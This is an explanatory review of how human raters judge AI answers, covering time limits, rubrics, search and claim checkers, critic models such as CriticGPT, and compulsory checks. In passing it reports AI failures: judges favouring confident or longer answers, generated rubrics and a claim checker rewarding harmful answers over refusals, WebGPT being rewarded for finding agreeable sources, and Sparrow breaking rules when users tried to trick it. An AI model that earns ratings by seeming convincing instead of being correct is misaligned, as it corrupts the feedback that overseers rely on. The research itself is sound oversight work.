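Judging statements is the closest of these tasks to a rater's work, and tripling the time improved performance on it by only eight or nine points. Participants judged the statements after the main task, though, so the result partly reflects what they remembered. A rater with the documents still open might gain more from extra time.

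The essays improved much more, but mainly among people who began without the chatbot. Their scores rose by three points or more, compared with 1.2 points for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it only at the start. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early answers from the chatbot narrowed people's thinking, so they benefited less from the extra time. Raters are usually in the same position, because they see the AI's answer before working out their own. Asking raters to sketch an answer first might make longer review more useful, but the experiment did not test this.

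Longer time also had an apparent drawback. Among people without a chatbot, the difference between the number of arguments for their side and the number against it grew from 2.5 to 4.4. The researchers took this as a sign that thinking alone for longer can entrench a one-sided view. However, the total number of arguments grew almost in proportion, from 3.0 to 5.1. Essays written in less time were already almost as one-sided, so the extra time mostly made the essays longer.

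Time pressure may also make people more willing to accept AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry relied too much on advice that appeared before they had made their own decision, and they also answered faster. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. The results were mixed overall, but this one suggests that tight time limits are especially risky when raters start from an AI's answer.

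### When slower raters are more accurate

Many projects record how long raters take, even if they do not set different time limits. The largest useful example is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emission figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors.

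The time participants spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy (less than 0.04). After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower participants were somewhat more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones, so some of them may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct figures from wrong ones. Developers should therefore measure both kinds of error when they test longer review times.

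*Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labeling, found a similar imbalance. Slower workers identified slightly more of what a video contained (a correlation of 0.227), but their labels were hardly more likely to be correct (0.036).

Such correlations understate how much extra time can help, because they mix slow raters who are checking a source with those who are confused or have left the room. The effect also depends on the item. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that slower workers gave better answers on some items, worse answers on others, and equally good answers on the rest. Accuracy was lowest among the very fastest and very slowest judgments.

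### Time that raters do not use, or use badly

Raters who are given more time may not use it. In pilot tests by Zhi and colleagues, people with no limit finished in 20 minutes on average, so a 30-minute allowance would have made little difference to many of them. The main experiment avoided this problem by keeping everyone on the task until time ran out. Commercial projects rarely do that, and raters paid a fixed amount per item have a reason to submit early.

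Rating times alone make it hard to tell whether a quick rater was careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest was a professional reader who kept a steady pace, and the researchers treat this rater's scores as valid. The rater may have been skilled, but probably also skimmed, because reading two stories of about 500 words each in 108 seconds means reading more than 500 words a minute, roughly twice an ordinary speed, with no time left to score six qualities.

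Some tasks need very little time. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people who saw each image for one second classified images about as accurately as people in an earlier project who had no time limit. Paying for more viewing time on such items would not improve accuracy.

Fatigue can cancel the benefit of longer reviews, though reviewers do not always tire. One explanation for the poor results on large code reviews is that programmers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then tire. But in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts to decide which one a human had written, and they did as well at the end of a session as at the beginning. Short comparisons may be less tiring than tracing the logic of a program.

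Raters can also spend their time on the wrong check. In the emissions study, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, even though those rules appeared on every screen. Comparing the digits again would not have revealed these errors.

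Rating instructions sometimes rule out the check that a claim needs. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) allowed raters to consult outside sources briefly but advised against extensive research. This keeps costs predictable, but raters who follow such advice cannot use extra time to trace a doubtful claim to its origin.

A developer can choose a time limit by giving comparable groups of raters the same gold-labeled items with limits of, for example, 3, 10 and 30 minutes. If accuracy is still rising at 30 minutes, the raters need more time. If accuracy levels off early and is still low, the raters lack the knowledge or tools they need, and the developer can stop paying for the extra minutes.

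## Rubrics

In the emissions study, participants compared digits when they should have asked what counts as an emission. A rubric directs a rater's attention by listing what to check. She answers several narrow questions, such as whether the response gives the right dose, instead of forming one overall impression, and a formula combines her answers into a score. Whoever writes the rubric decides in advance how much a good layout makes up for a wrong dose, so the rater doesn't have to.

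### A wrong dose under weighted criteria

In the earlier example of two answers about a medicine, the right dose is 10 mg. Answer A gives this dose in two plain sentences. Answer B recommends 100 mg in a confident, well-organized page that also covers side effects and warns people with weak kidneys to take less. A rater who scores overall quality from 1 to 7 might give A a 4 and B a 6. The table scores the same answers on five weighted criteria invented for this example.

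| Criterion | Points if met | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose of 10 mg | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Recommends more than 20 mg | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Warns people with weak kidneys to take less | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists common side effects | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has clear headings | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 0 |

Answer A now wins, but only because the rubric's author chose sensible criteria and weights. If every criterion counted for one point, with a point off for the overdose, B would win by 2 to 1. If the author had forgotten the two criteria about the dose, B would win by 10 to 0.

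The wording of the criteria also matters. Because they name the dose, a crowd rater who knows nothing about the medicine can apply them correctly, so a pharmacist can write the rubric once for many raters to use. If she had written "states the correct dose" and "recommends a dangerous dose" instead, a rater who trusted B's confidently written page would have given B the full 20 points and A none.

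### From general guidelines to criteria for one prompt

The broadest rubrics are guidelines that apply to every output, such as InstructGPT's instruction to reward humility about what one knows. They are easy to write, but each rater has to work out what they mean for the answer she is rating and which matter most.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used narrower rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it introduced in 2022. One rule was that the chatbot must not pretend to be human. Raters judged each rule separately instead of giving one overall verdict on an answer, and DeepMind trained reward models that took the rule into account. The ratings therefore recorded which rule an answer had broken, information that an overall preference label does not contain.

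DeepMind (2022) reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often as Sparrow when participants tried to trick the models. Sparrow still broke them in 8% of these attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging rules one at a time, because raters also saw sourced evidence for Sparrow's factual claims.

The most specific rubrics are written for a single prompt. Physicians wrote such rubrics for HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of how well models answer health questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces one of these rubrics, for a question from someone in labor at a rural health post without a surgical unit. An answer earns 10 points for advising the person to arrange immediate transport with the staff and 8 for listing common complications, and it loses 10 for recommending unverified treatments such as herbal steam for a fever. The score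 is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, which is 75 for this prompt.

Dhole also tested whether specific criteria help AI judges. Several judges picked the better of two answers more often when given criteria for the individual prompt than when given broader ones, which both answers often met. But the test was easy, because physicians wrote the better answers and a model produced the worse ones by following rubrics for unrelated prompts. A judge with a rubric for the right prompt can spot such answers immediately.

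### How often physicians agree on a criterion

An AI model normally decides whether an answer meets HealthBench's criteria. To check the model's decisions, the project also collected judgments from physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. The judgments covered 34 criteria that apply to many prompts, so the results don't show how well physicians agree on criteria written for one prompt.

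The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Physician agreement in HealthBench's report was 55% to 75%, probably because it was calculated differently. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.36 if every case had exactly two graders. So experts can disagree often even on narrow yes-or-no questions, much as GDPval's professionals did when comparing whole pieces of work.

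Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the most disputed criteria would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

Missing information mattered more. When the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context that a doctor would need, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. The odds were not higher for prompts about questions that medicine has not settled. A developer may therefore gain more by adding the patient's age or medical history to the prompt than by refining the rubric, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

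### Rubrics written by people and by models

The most direct evidence on human raters comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known preferred answer. Specialists wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for every prompt without seeing the answers. Two experienced raters then chose the better answer in 100 randomly drawn pairs, using either these rubrics or ones generated by Google's Gemini model. The raters were right 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61.0% with the generated ones.

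The sample was only 100 pairs, so the margin of error on the lower figure is about ten points, but chance cannot explain a gap of 31 points. A more serious weakness is that nobody rated the pairs without a rubric. If the two raters would have scored 85% unaided, the human-written rubrics raised the score by 7 points and the generated ones lowered it by 24. If they would have scored 60%, the generated rubrics did no harm and the human-written ones raised the score by 32 points.

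Zhang and colleagues did test AI judges without a rubric. The last row of the table averages their results for seven such judges, each of which also wrote its own rubrics.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, 100 pairs | Not tested | 61.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini, 100 pairs | Not reported | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Average of seven AI judges, all pairs | 50.4% | 56.2% | 82.6% |

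Without a rubric, the AI judges did no better than chance, and good criteria raised their accuracy by 32 points. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs of answers, because Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult ones, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human raters may also start well above 50%, which would leave less room for improvement.

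The generated rubrics failed mainly because their criteria differed from the specialists'. Five methods of generating them recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that the specialists had written, and more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the specialists' lists. Generating more rubrics per prompt barely changed the judges' accuracy, whereas one Gemini judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two of the human-written criteria to 85.3% with eight.

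### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often revise a rubric when raters disagree about what it means. Clearer wording should increase agreement, but raters may agree on a reading that the experts never intended. Suppose a criterion says a summary should be "relevant", which some raters take to mean complete and others to mean brief. A new version that specifies completeness will end the disagreement, even if the experts meant brief.

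Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this kind of revision with five AI judges and used human ratings only to check the results. They split each rubric into separate criteria, found those the judges disagreed on most, and had another model rewrite them.

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges on a set of news summaries from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale that corrects for chance. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria achieved little of this increase, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges' agreement with experts who had rated the same summaries did not improve (the estimated change was −0.007, with a margin of error of about ±0.03). On HealthBench and a set of everyday conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' standard for a real effect.

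People may respond differently to clearer wording, but Han and Kim's experiment cannot show whether they do. Human raters can also agree on a wrong verdict. In the medicine example, a rubric without the two dose criteria would lead every careful rater to the same 10 to 0 verdict in favor of the dangerous answer, and a developer who judged the rubric by agreement alone would think it excellent.

### When raters fall back on an overall impression

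A rubric changes the verdict only if raters judge each criterion separately. If a rater decides she likes an answer and then marks every criterion in its favor, the weighted total just reflects her overall impression. Similarly, crowd raters reported more factual errors in answers that had merely been placed under the wrong question.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw evaluators do this while using a detailed rating form. Three academics scored answers from four chatbots in three rounds. In the first, they rated each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and consistency, and explained their scores. Two other team members then compared the scores with the explanations.

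In their explanations, evaluators often addressed the wrong criterion, confusing correctness with depth and relevance with consistency. They gave high scores alongside critical comments and treated long answers with many references as more credible, even when the references were poor. The researchers concluded that the evaluators had reduced the criteria to a few broad impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was.

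In the second round, the researchers simplified the form by removing the names of the criteria and leaving only the questions, but the confusion continued. When one chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, the three evaluators scored its relevance at the minimum, the middle and the maximum of the scale. In the third round, the evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about errors and described what they found. One prompt concerned changes to a UNESCO charter that does not exist. A chatbot pointed this out but listed the changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

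The study is weak evidence about raters in general. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and deciding which criterion an explanation concerned required judgment. The prompts also changed between rounds, so the study cannot show which form worked best. Still, the evaluators were researchers who knew they were looking for errors, and hurried crowd raters seem unlikely to distinguish a dozen abstract qualities more reliably.

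Raters should be less prone to this tendency when criteria name an observable feature than when they are abstract. For example, a rater's general impression of a response is less likely to affect the judgment of whether it "states a dose of 10 mg" than whether it "is correct." A developer can also show criteria one at a time, as in Sparrow's rule-by-rule judgments, or assign them to different raters, since a rater who checks only the dose has less reason to consider the layout.

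### Missing criteria and wrong weights

A rater who follows a rubric faithfully will overlook whatever its author forgot. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric gives credit to an answer that asks for the rate. The generated rubric checks only the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a precise but meaningless sum.

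Missing criteria did the most damage on safety questions. AI judges using model-generated rubrics chose the right answer on only 25% to 39% of these questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With human-written rubrics, they were right at least 88% of the time. The generated rubrics often listed the details a harmful request had asked for but didn't include refusal as an option, so refusals scored low and harmful answers scored high. An incomplete rubric can therefore do more harm than random guessing, because it pushes every judge who uses it toward the same wrong answer.

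Wrong weights can have a similar effect even if nothing is missing. One AI judge in RubricBench compared a nearly correct answer with a worse one, neither of which named a real NFL quarterback as required. It chose between them by counting how many of the other criteria each met, as though all were equally important. Another judge identified that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required but still chose it for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard requirements from desirable features, or giving explicit weights. For a dangerous dose, a hard requirement is safer than any number of points, because an answer cannot make up for the dose by including headings and listing side effects.

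Overlapping criteria can also distort a rubric's weights without its author noticing. In the physicians' rubric for the person in labor, four criteria worth 37 of the 75 positive points reward advice to seek help or get to a better-equipped facility, and a fifth takes off 10 points if that advice is missing. The physicians may have intended this emphasis, since transfer could save the patient's life. But Dhole found that a model writing rubrics from similar examples often wrote overlapping criteria like these, and that overlap may not reflect any judgment of importance.

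When a rubric mostly lists things to include, raters who follow it tend to favor long answers. *RESEARCHQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) scored AI-written answers to research questions by how fully they covered each point in a rubric. When the researchers lifted the limit of about 250 words, one system's answers grew from an average of 267 words to 1,431, and its score rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. The longer answers may have been more informative, but the rubric did not penalize errors, so the score would have risen even if the added text also contained some.

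### Criteria that raters cannot check

A criterion can be important and clearly worded but still useless to a rater who can't tell whether an answer meets it. Participants in the emissions study had this trouble with its rules on what counts as an emission.

Even a careful rater cannot apply some criteria. Yifei and colleagues had 31 people, nearly all PhD students, examine rubrics that a model had written for questions in their fields. When the model wrote criteria without source documents, the experts marked 11% of them as empty, unclear or mistaken. Some required an answer to discuss a paper that does not exist, and a rater who does not check may reward an answer for inventing the paper. The researchers reduced the problem by drawing many of the criteria from published survey articles and discarding those whose papers they could not find.

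Other criteria are easy to check but test the wrong thing. A rater can confirm in seconds that an answer cites a particular study linking endometriosis to heart disease, but she has to read the study to know whether the answer describes its findings correctly. If an author keeps only the criteria that raters can judge quickly, the rubric will test only how good an answer looks.

One remedy is to put the necessary knowledge into the criterion, as with the 10 mg dose. This works for facts that the rubric's author knows in advance, but not for an unexpected false claim. A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" covers that claim in principle, but the rater then needs the same knowledge or research as she would without a rubric.

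### Writing and revising a rubric

Dhole describes writing a rubric for each prompt as tedious and mentally demanding even for an expert, who must anticipate both good answers and dangerous mistakes. For RubricBench, two people drafted each rubric independently. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that both supported and removing vague or inessential ones. The team also checked for contradictions and overlaps, and tested the rubrics on new answers.

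Even experts' rubrics need such checks. In the physicians' rubric for the person in labor, an answer earns 7 points for saying that light pressure may help when labor is slow, but loses 10 under another criterion for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have had different techniques in mind, but a rater could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence.

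RubricBench's specialists wrote their criteria before seeing any answers so that they would not tailor them to a favorite, but this meant they could not plan for mistakes they had never seen. A developer can keep the benefit by writing the first version from the prompt alone, then adding criteria for serious errors found in a trial batch. The revised rubric should then be tested on fresh answers with gold labels. If raters agree more but accept as many wrong answers as before, the revision has not helped. Models also change, and a rubric that caught last year's typical mistakes may miss this year's, so raters need a place to report serious errors that no criterion covers.

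## Fact-checking tools and AI assistance

A rater whose rubric includes a check for factual errors still needs a way to find them. Tools can help by providing evidence from outside the answer or by highlighting the part that looks wrong.

| Tool | What the rater sees | Errors it exposes best |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Pages that match her own query | Invented references, wrong dates and other claims she thinks to look up |
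| Quotations supplied with the answer | Passages the model chose as support | Claims that go beyond their source |
| Code execution | The program's output or an error message | Crashes and wrong results on the inputs she tries |
| Automatic claim checker | A verdict on each claim in the answer | A single false statement in a long answer |
| AI-written critique | Comments attached to parts of the answer | Faults she would not know to look for |

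The last two tools also do some of the rater's judging for her. This saves time, but she may repeat a tool's mistakes.

### Searching for sources or supplying them

Web search helps only the raters who use it, and telling crowd raters to search was not enough in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

Skywork AI, a company that publishes reward models, required its raters to use a search engine whenever a comparison involved checking facts (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). To judge code, the raters had a language model run the program. They could also consult other AI models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

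To test whether this procedure produced better labels, Liu and colleagues had the same raters label three similar sets of comparisons, each in a different way. They then used each set to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 on standard tests. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with tools increased it to 3.2. The sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the first two gains are hard to distinguish. The third is clearly larger, but the tools came with detailed written instructions, so it is unclear from this experiment which of the two helped more.

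OpenAI had earlier tried to spare raters from searching for evidence themselves. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. While browsing, the model could quote a passage, which the system saved with the page's title and domain name. The model then wrote its answer from the saved passages. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each shown with its passages, and were told to favor relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy support. DeepMind's GopherCite took a similar approach in 2022.

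Quotations make the rater's task easier because she only has to check whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. But the passage may be wrong, and the model selects which passages she sees. Training on her ratings can therefore reward a model for finding a page that supports its answer, even if better pages contradict it. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time.

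Nakano and colleagues found that 56% of the time, raters preferred the best model's answers to answers written by people using the same browser. This shows that the model wrote good answers by the raters' standards, but it doesn't show how many rating errors the quotations prevented.

### Reading sources or reading an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much sources improve people's judgments and whether an AI's explanation works as well. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

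One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had found for each claim. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had generated from the same passages. A fourth saw both the passages and GPT-3.5's explanation. A fifth saw two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

Participants without help were right 59% of the time, those with passages 73%, and those with one explanation 74%. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. However, the explanation's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those it made participants much less accurate. The table splits each group's results by whether the explanation was right, including groups that did not see it.

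| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, participants did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they seldom noticed a problem. Many wrote that the explanation was convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

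Participants scored 74% by judging the verdicts themselves, but would have scored 78% by copying every one. They corrected about a third of the wrong verdicts but also rejected 13% of the right ones, which were far more common.

People who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation was that he had died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so raters who follow them will be right more often but will have fewer clues when the model is wrong.

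### Running code and checking claims automatically

Running a program gives a rater evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI judges instead of human raters. Each judge chose between a correct solution to a hard programming problem and an incorrect one by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, perhaps because they favored code that resembled their own. Running the code raised the accuracy of one judge from 38% to 72%.

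On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the same tool's code execution lowered their accuracy by up to nine points. The researchers suspect that running the code introduced new errors.

To check factual answers, Findeis and colleagues adapted SAFE, an automatic claim checker from 2024. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into single claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. "Construction began in 1173" might become "Construction of the Leaning Tower of Pisa began in 1173". It then discards irrelevant claims, searches the web for evidence on the rest, and decides whether the results support them. Its developers reported that it sometimes did better than non-expert human raters.

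To test their version, Findeis and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer in each pair. Three non-expert raters preferred the more accurate answer in 77% of the cases where they picked a winner. The raters called a tie 18% of the time, so they picked the more accurate answer in only about 63% of all cases.

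| Judge of the same pairs | Without claim checker | With claim checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

The checker made a large difference to the judge with the short prompt but hardly any to the judge with the detailed prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer first. A developer should therefore try better instructions before crediting a gain to search. The experiment does not show how well human raters would have done with the checker's verdicts.

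The judge needed both tools and a procedure that made it check particular claims. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and code execution without prescribed steps for using them, its accuracy did not notably improve.

Claim checkers can be wrong even when they follow their procedure, because the model interprets the search results and nothing in the system checks whether the pages it finds are accurate. A checker can also apply the wrong criterion. Given two responses to a harmful request, the system sometimes checked their facts and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal.

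Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires gold labels, which also contain errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 tests, each asking whether a document supports a statement. They selected 344 items on which at least one of four AI models disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three AI judges considered sound. The researchers reviewed these items themselves and decided that the human label was wrong on 117, the model was wrong on 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. One ambiguous item depended on whether a reader would know that "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

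The researchers therefore judged at least 6.7% of the human labels to be wrong. Correcting them and removing the ambiguous items moved MiniCheck, a small specialized checker, from second place to fifth among nine models. This method can't find a wrong label that all four models agree with. The reviewers also read the models' reasoning before deciding, so a persuasive but mistaken argument could have influenced them, as it did the participants in the study by Si and colleagues.

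### Critiques of code

A claim checker examines one fact at a time, but a bug in a program often comes from how its parts interact. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on such problems. In one example, the task was to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". The answer checked that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could pass the check. It also exaggerated some lesser problems in the same code.

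*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT. To create errors with known locations, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

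Contractors then reviewed the altered programs. They reported a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline items. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. An ordinary version of ChatGPT told to review the code did too, so CriticGPT's training on inserted bugs cannot fully explain the result. McAleese and colleagues believe that some people could outperform these models, but consider the contractors typical of the experienced people OpenAI used in practice.

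They give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, starting with the most important. The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The reviews were shorter even with fifty minutes to write them, and more time would do little to help a contractor who didn't know the library.

The critics that wrote more comments caught more bugs, but they also made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist. A rater who believes a false report may reject a correct program.

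McAleese and colleagues therefore tested teams in which a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete, reword or add to them. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The test used bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally and a contractor had already caught, so they were easier for people to find than the inserted ones.

Teams of contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. They made fewer trivial or false complaints than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided contractors. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time.

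One experiment suggests that fuller critiques can lead to better ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, this reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

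The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates the benefit. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which may have contained more errors to begin with. Without gold labels, it is also unclear whether the reviewers found real errors or accepted false ones from the critique.

In another experiment, which did have gold labels, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution to a difficult competition problem without running the code. They chose between one solution that passed the official tests and one that failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them. Critiques may therefore help least on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where raters also struggle most, and running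 tests is a better check when they exist.

### When raters share the tool's mistakes

A tool can turn random errors into systematic ones, because raters who all read the same wrong explanation will often make the same mistake. Figures from Si and colleagues show how much this matters, assuming all claims in a column of their table are equally hard and participants err independently.

When the explanation was wrong, participants who saw it judged the claim correctly 35% of the time. A majority vote of three such participants would be right only 28% of the time, and adding more voters would lower accuracy further. Participants who saw passages were right on 54% of the same claims, and a majority of three would be right on 56%. With more voters, accuracy over all claims would approach 100% for the group with passages and 78%, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 itself, for the group with explanations. Real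 claims vary in difficulty, so neither group would follow these figures exactly, but voting cannot be relied on to remove an error that the tool has spread.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases from training data but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse.

AI errors can mislead experts too. In a July 2026 experiment reported in *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away, and their analysis covers 26 of these. The experts knew that the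 AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

The experts disagreed with only 44% of the AI's planted errors and 10% of its correct scores. They caught only 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, the largest error the scale allows. But they rarely changed their own scores in response to the AI, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

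Scoring the videos first may have protected the raters, since they already had their own scores to defend. The experiment didn't test this, because no group saw the AI's scores first.

The experts' average error on scores without planted errors fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. This gain is uncertain because the researcher who set the reference scores had also read those comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' first ratings, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Some of it may also have come from rating the same videos twice. The experts agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores, but moving toward the same score increases agreement whether or not that score is right.

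The AI caught at least one error that a vote among these experts would have missed. A video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, although it happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### What to show the rater

The results from Si and colleagues suggest that developers should show raters the evidence without the AI's verdict, at least where a shared error would be serious. When the AI's explanation was wrong, adding passages raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who saw only the passages reached 54%. Reading the passages and explanation together also took as long as reading the passages alone, so the explanation no longer saved time.

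Participants could not fully check the explanation and the passages against each other because both came from the same search. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict. GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time on those claims, compared with 80% on the others. Participants with passages also did worse on those claims. A second tool is more useful if it draws on different sources.

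Showing participants explanations for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where a single explanation was wrong. But it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right, because GPT-3.5 could produce a convincing argument for a falsehood. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation against it correctly put him fifth, but the one in favor repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. Participants often chose whichever side sounded stronger. Showing both sides might suit a tool that is often wrong, but GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. At that rate, overall accuracy would be about 69%, lower than with a single explanation.

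A developer that shows raters a tool's verdicts or critiques can have them record their own judgment first and require them to open the evidence behind each objection before accepting it. It can also plant wrong tool outputs among the ordinary ones, as Dong and colleagues did, and count how many each rater accepts. Raters who accept most of them are adding the tool's errors to the training data as human judgments.

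## Required checks and second reviews

Raters can easily ignore an instruction to check facts. A developer can make the check compulsory, so that the rating page won't accept a verdict until the rater has pasted in a source or run the program. The developer can also pay a second person to rate the item again or review the first rating, though either measure can become a formality.

### Steps that a rater cannot skip

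The table lists five required steps, the lapse that each one prevents, and how a rater can comply without doing the work.

| Required step | Lapse it prevents | How it becomes box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each claim separately | A false claim slips through in a good answer | She reads the first few claims and marks the rest "true" |
| Record a source and passage | She relies on memory or on the answer's tone | She pastes the first page that mentions the topic |
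| Run tests on code | She approves code that only looks right | She runs one easy input |
| Judge before seeing AI advice | She adopts the AI's verdict as her own | She enters anything, then copies the AI |
| Declare items beyond her competence | She guesses about an unfamiliar subject | She never declares, or declares every slow item |

Most of these steps leave a record, such as a link, a test log or a first verdict. The record helps only if someone inspects it, because a rater who learns that nobody opens her links has little reason to choose them carefully.

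### Judging claim by claim

A rater who gives a long answer one overall verdict could easily miss a false statement among many true ones. Requiring the rater to mark every claim means each one gets at least a brief look. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 AI answers to Japanese questions into 1,913 claims, or about 11 per answer. Their raters found evidence against 250 of them, about 1.5 per answer.

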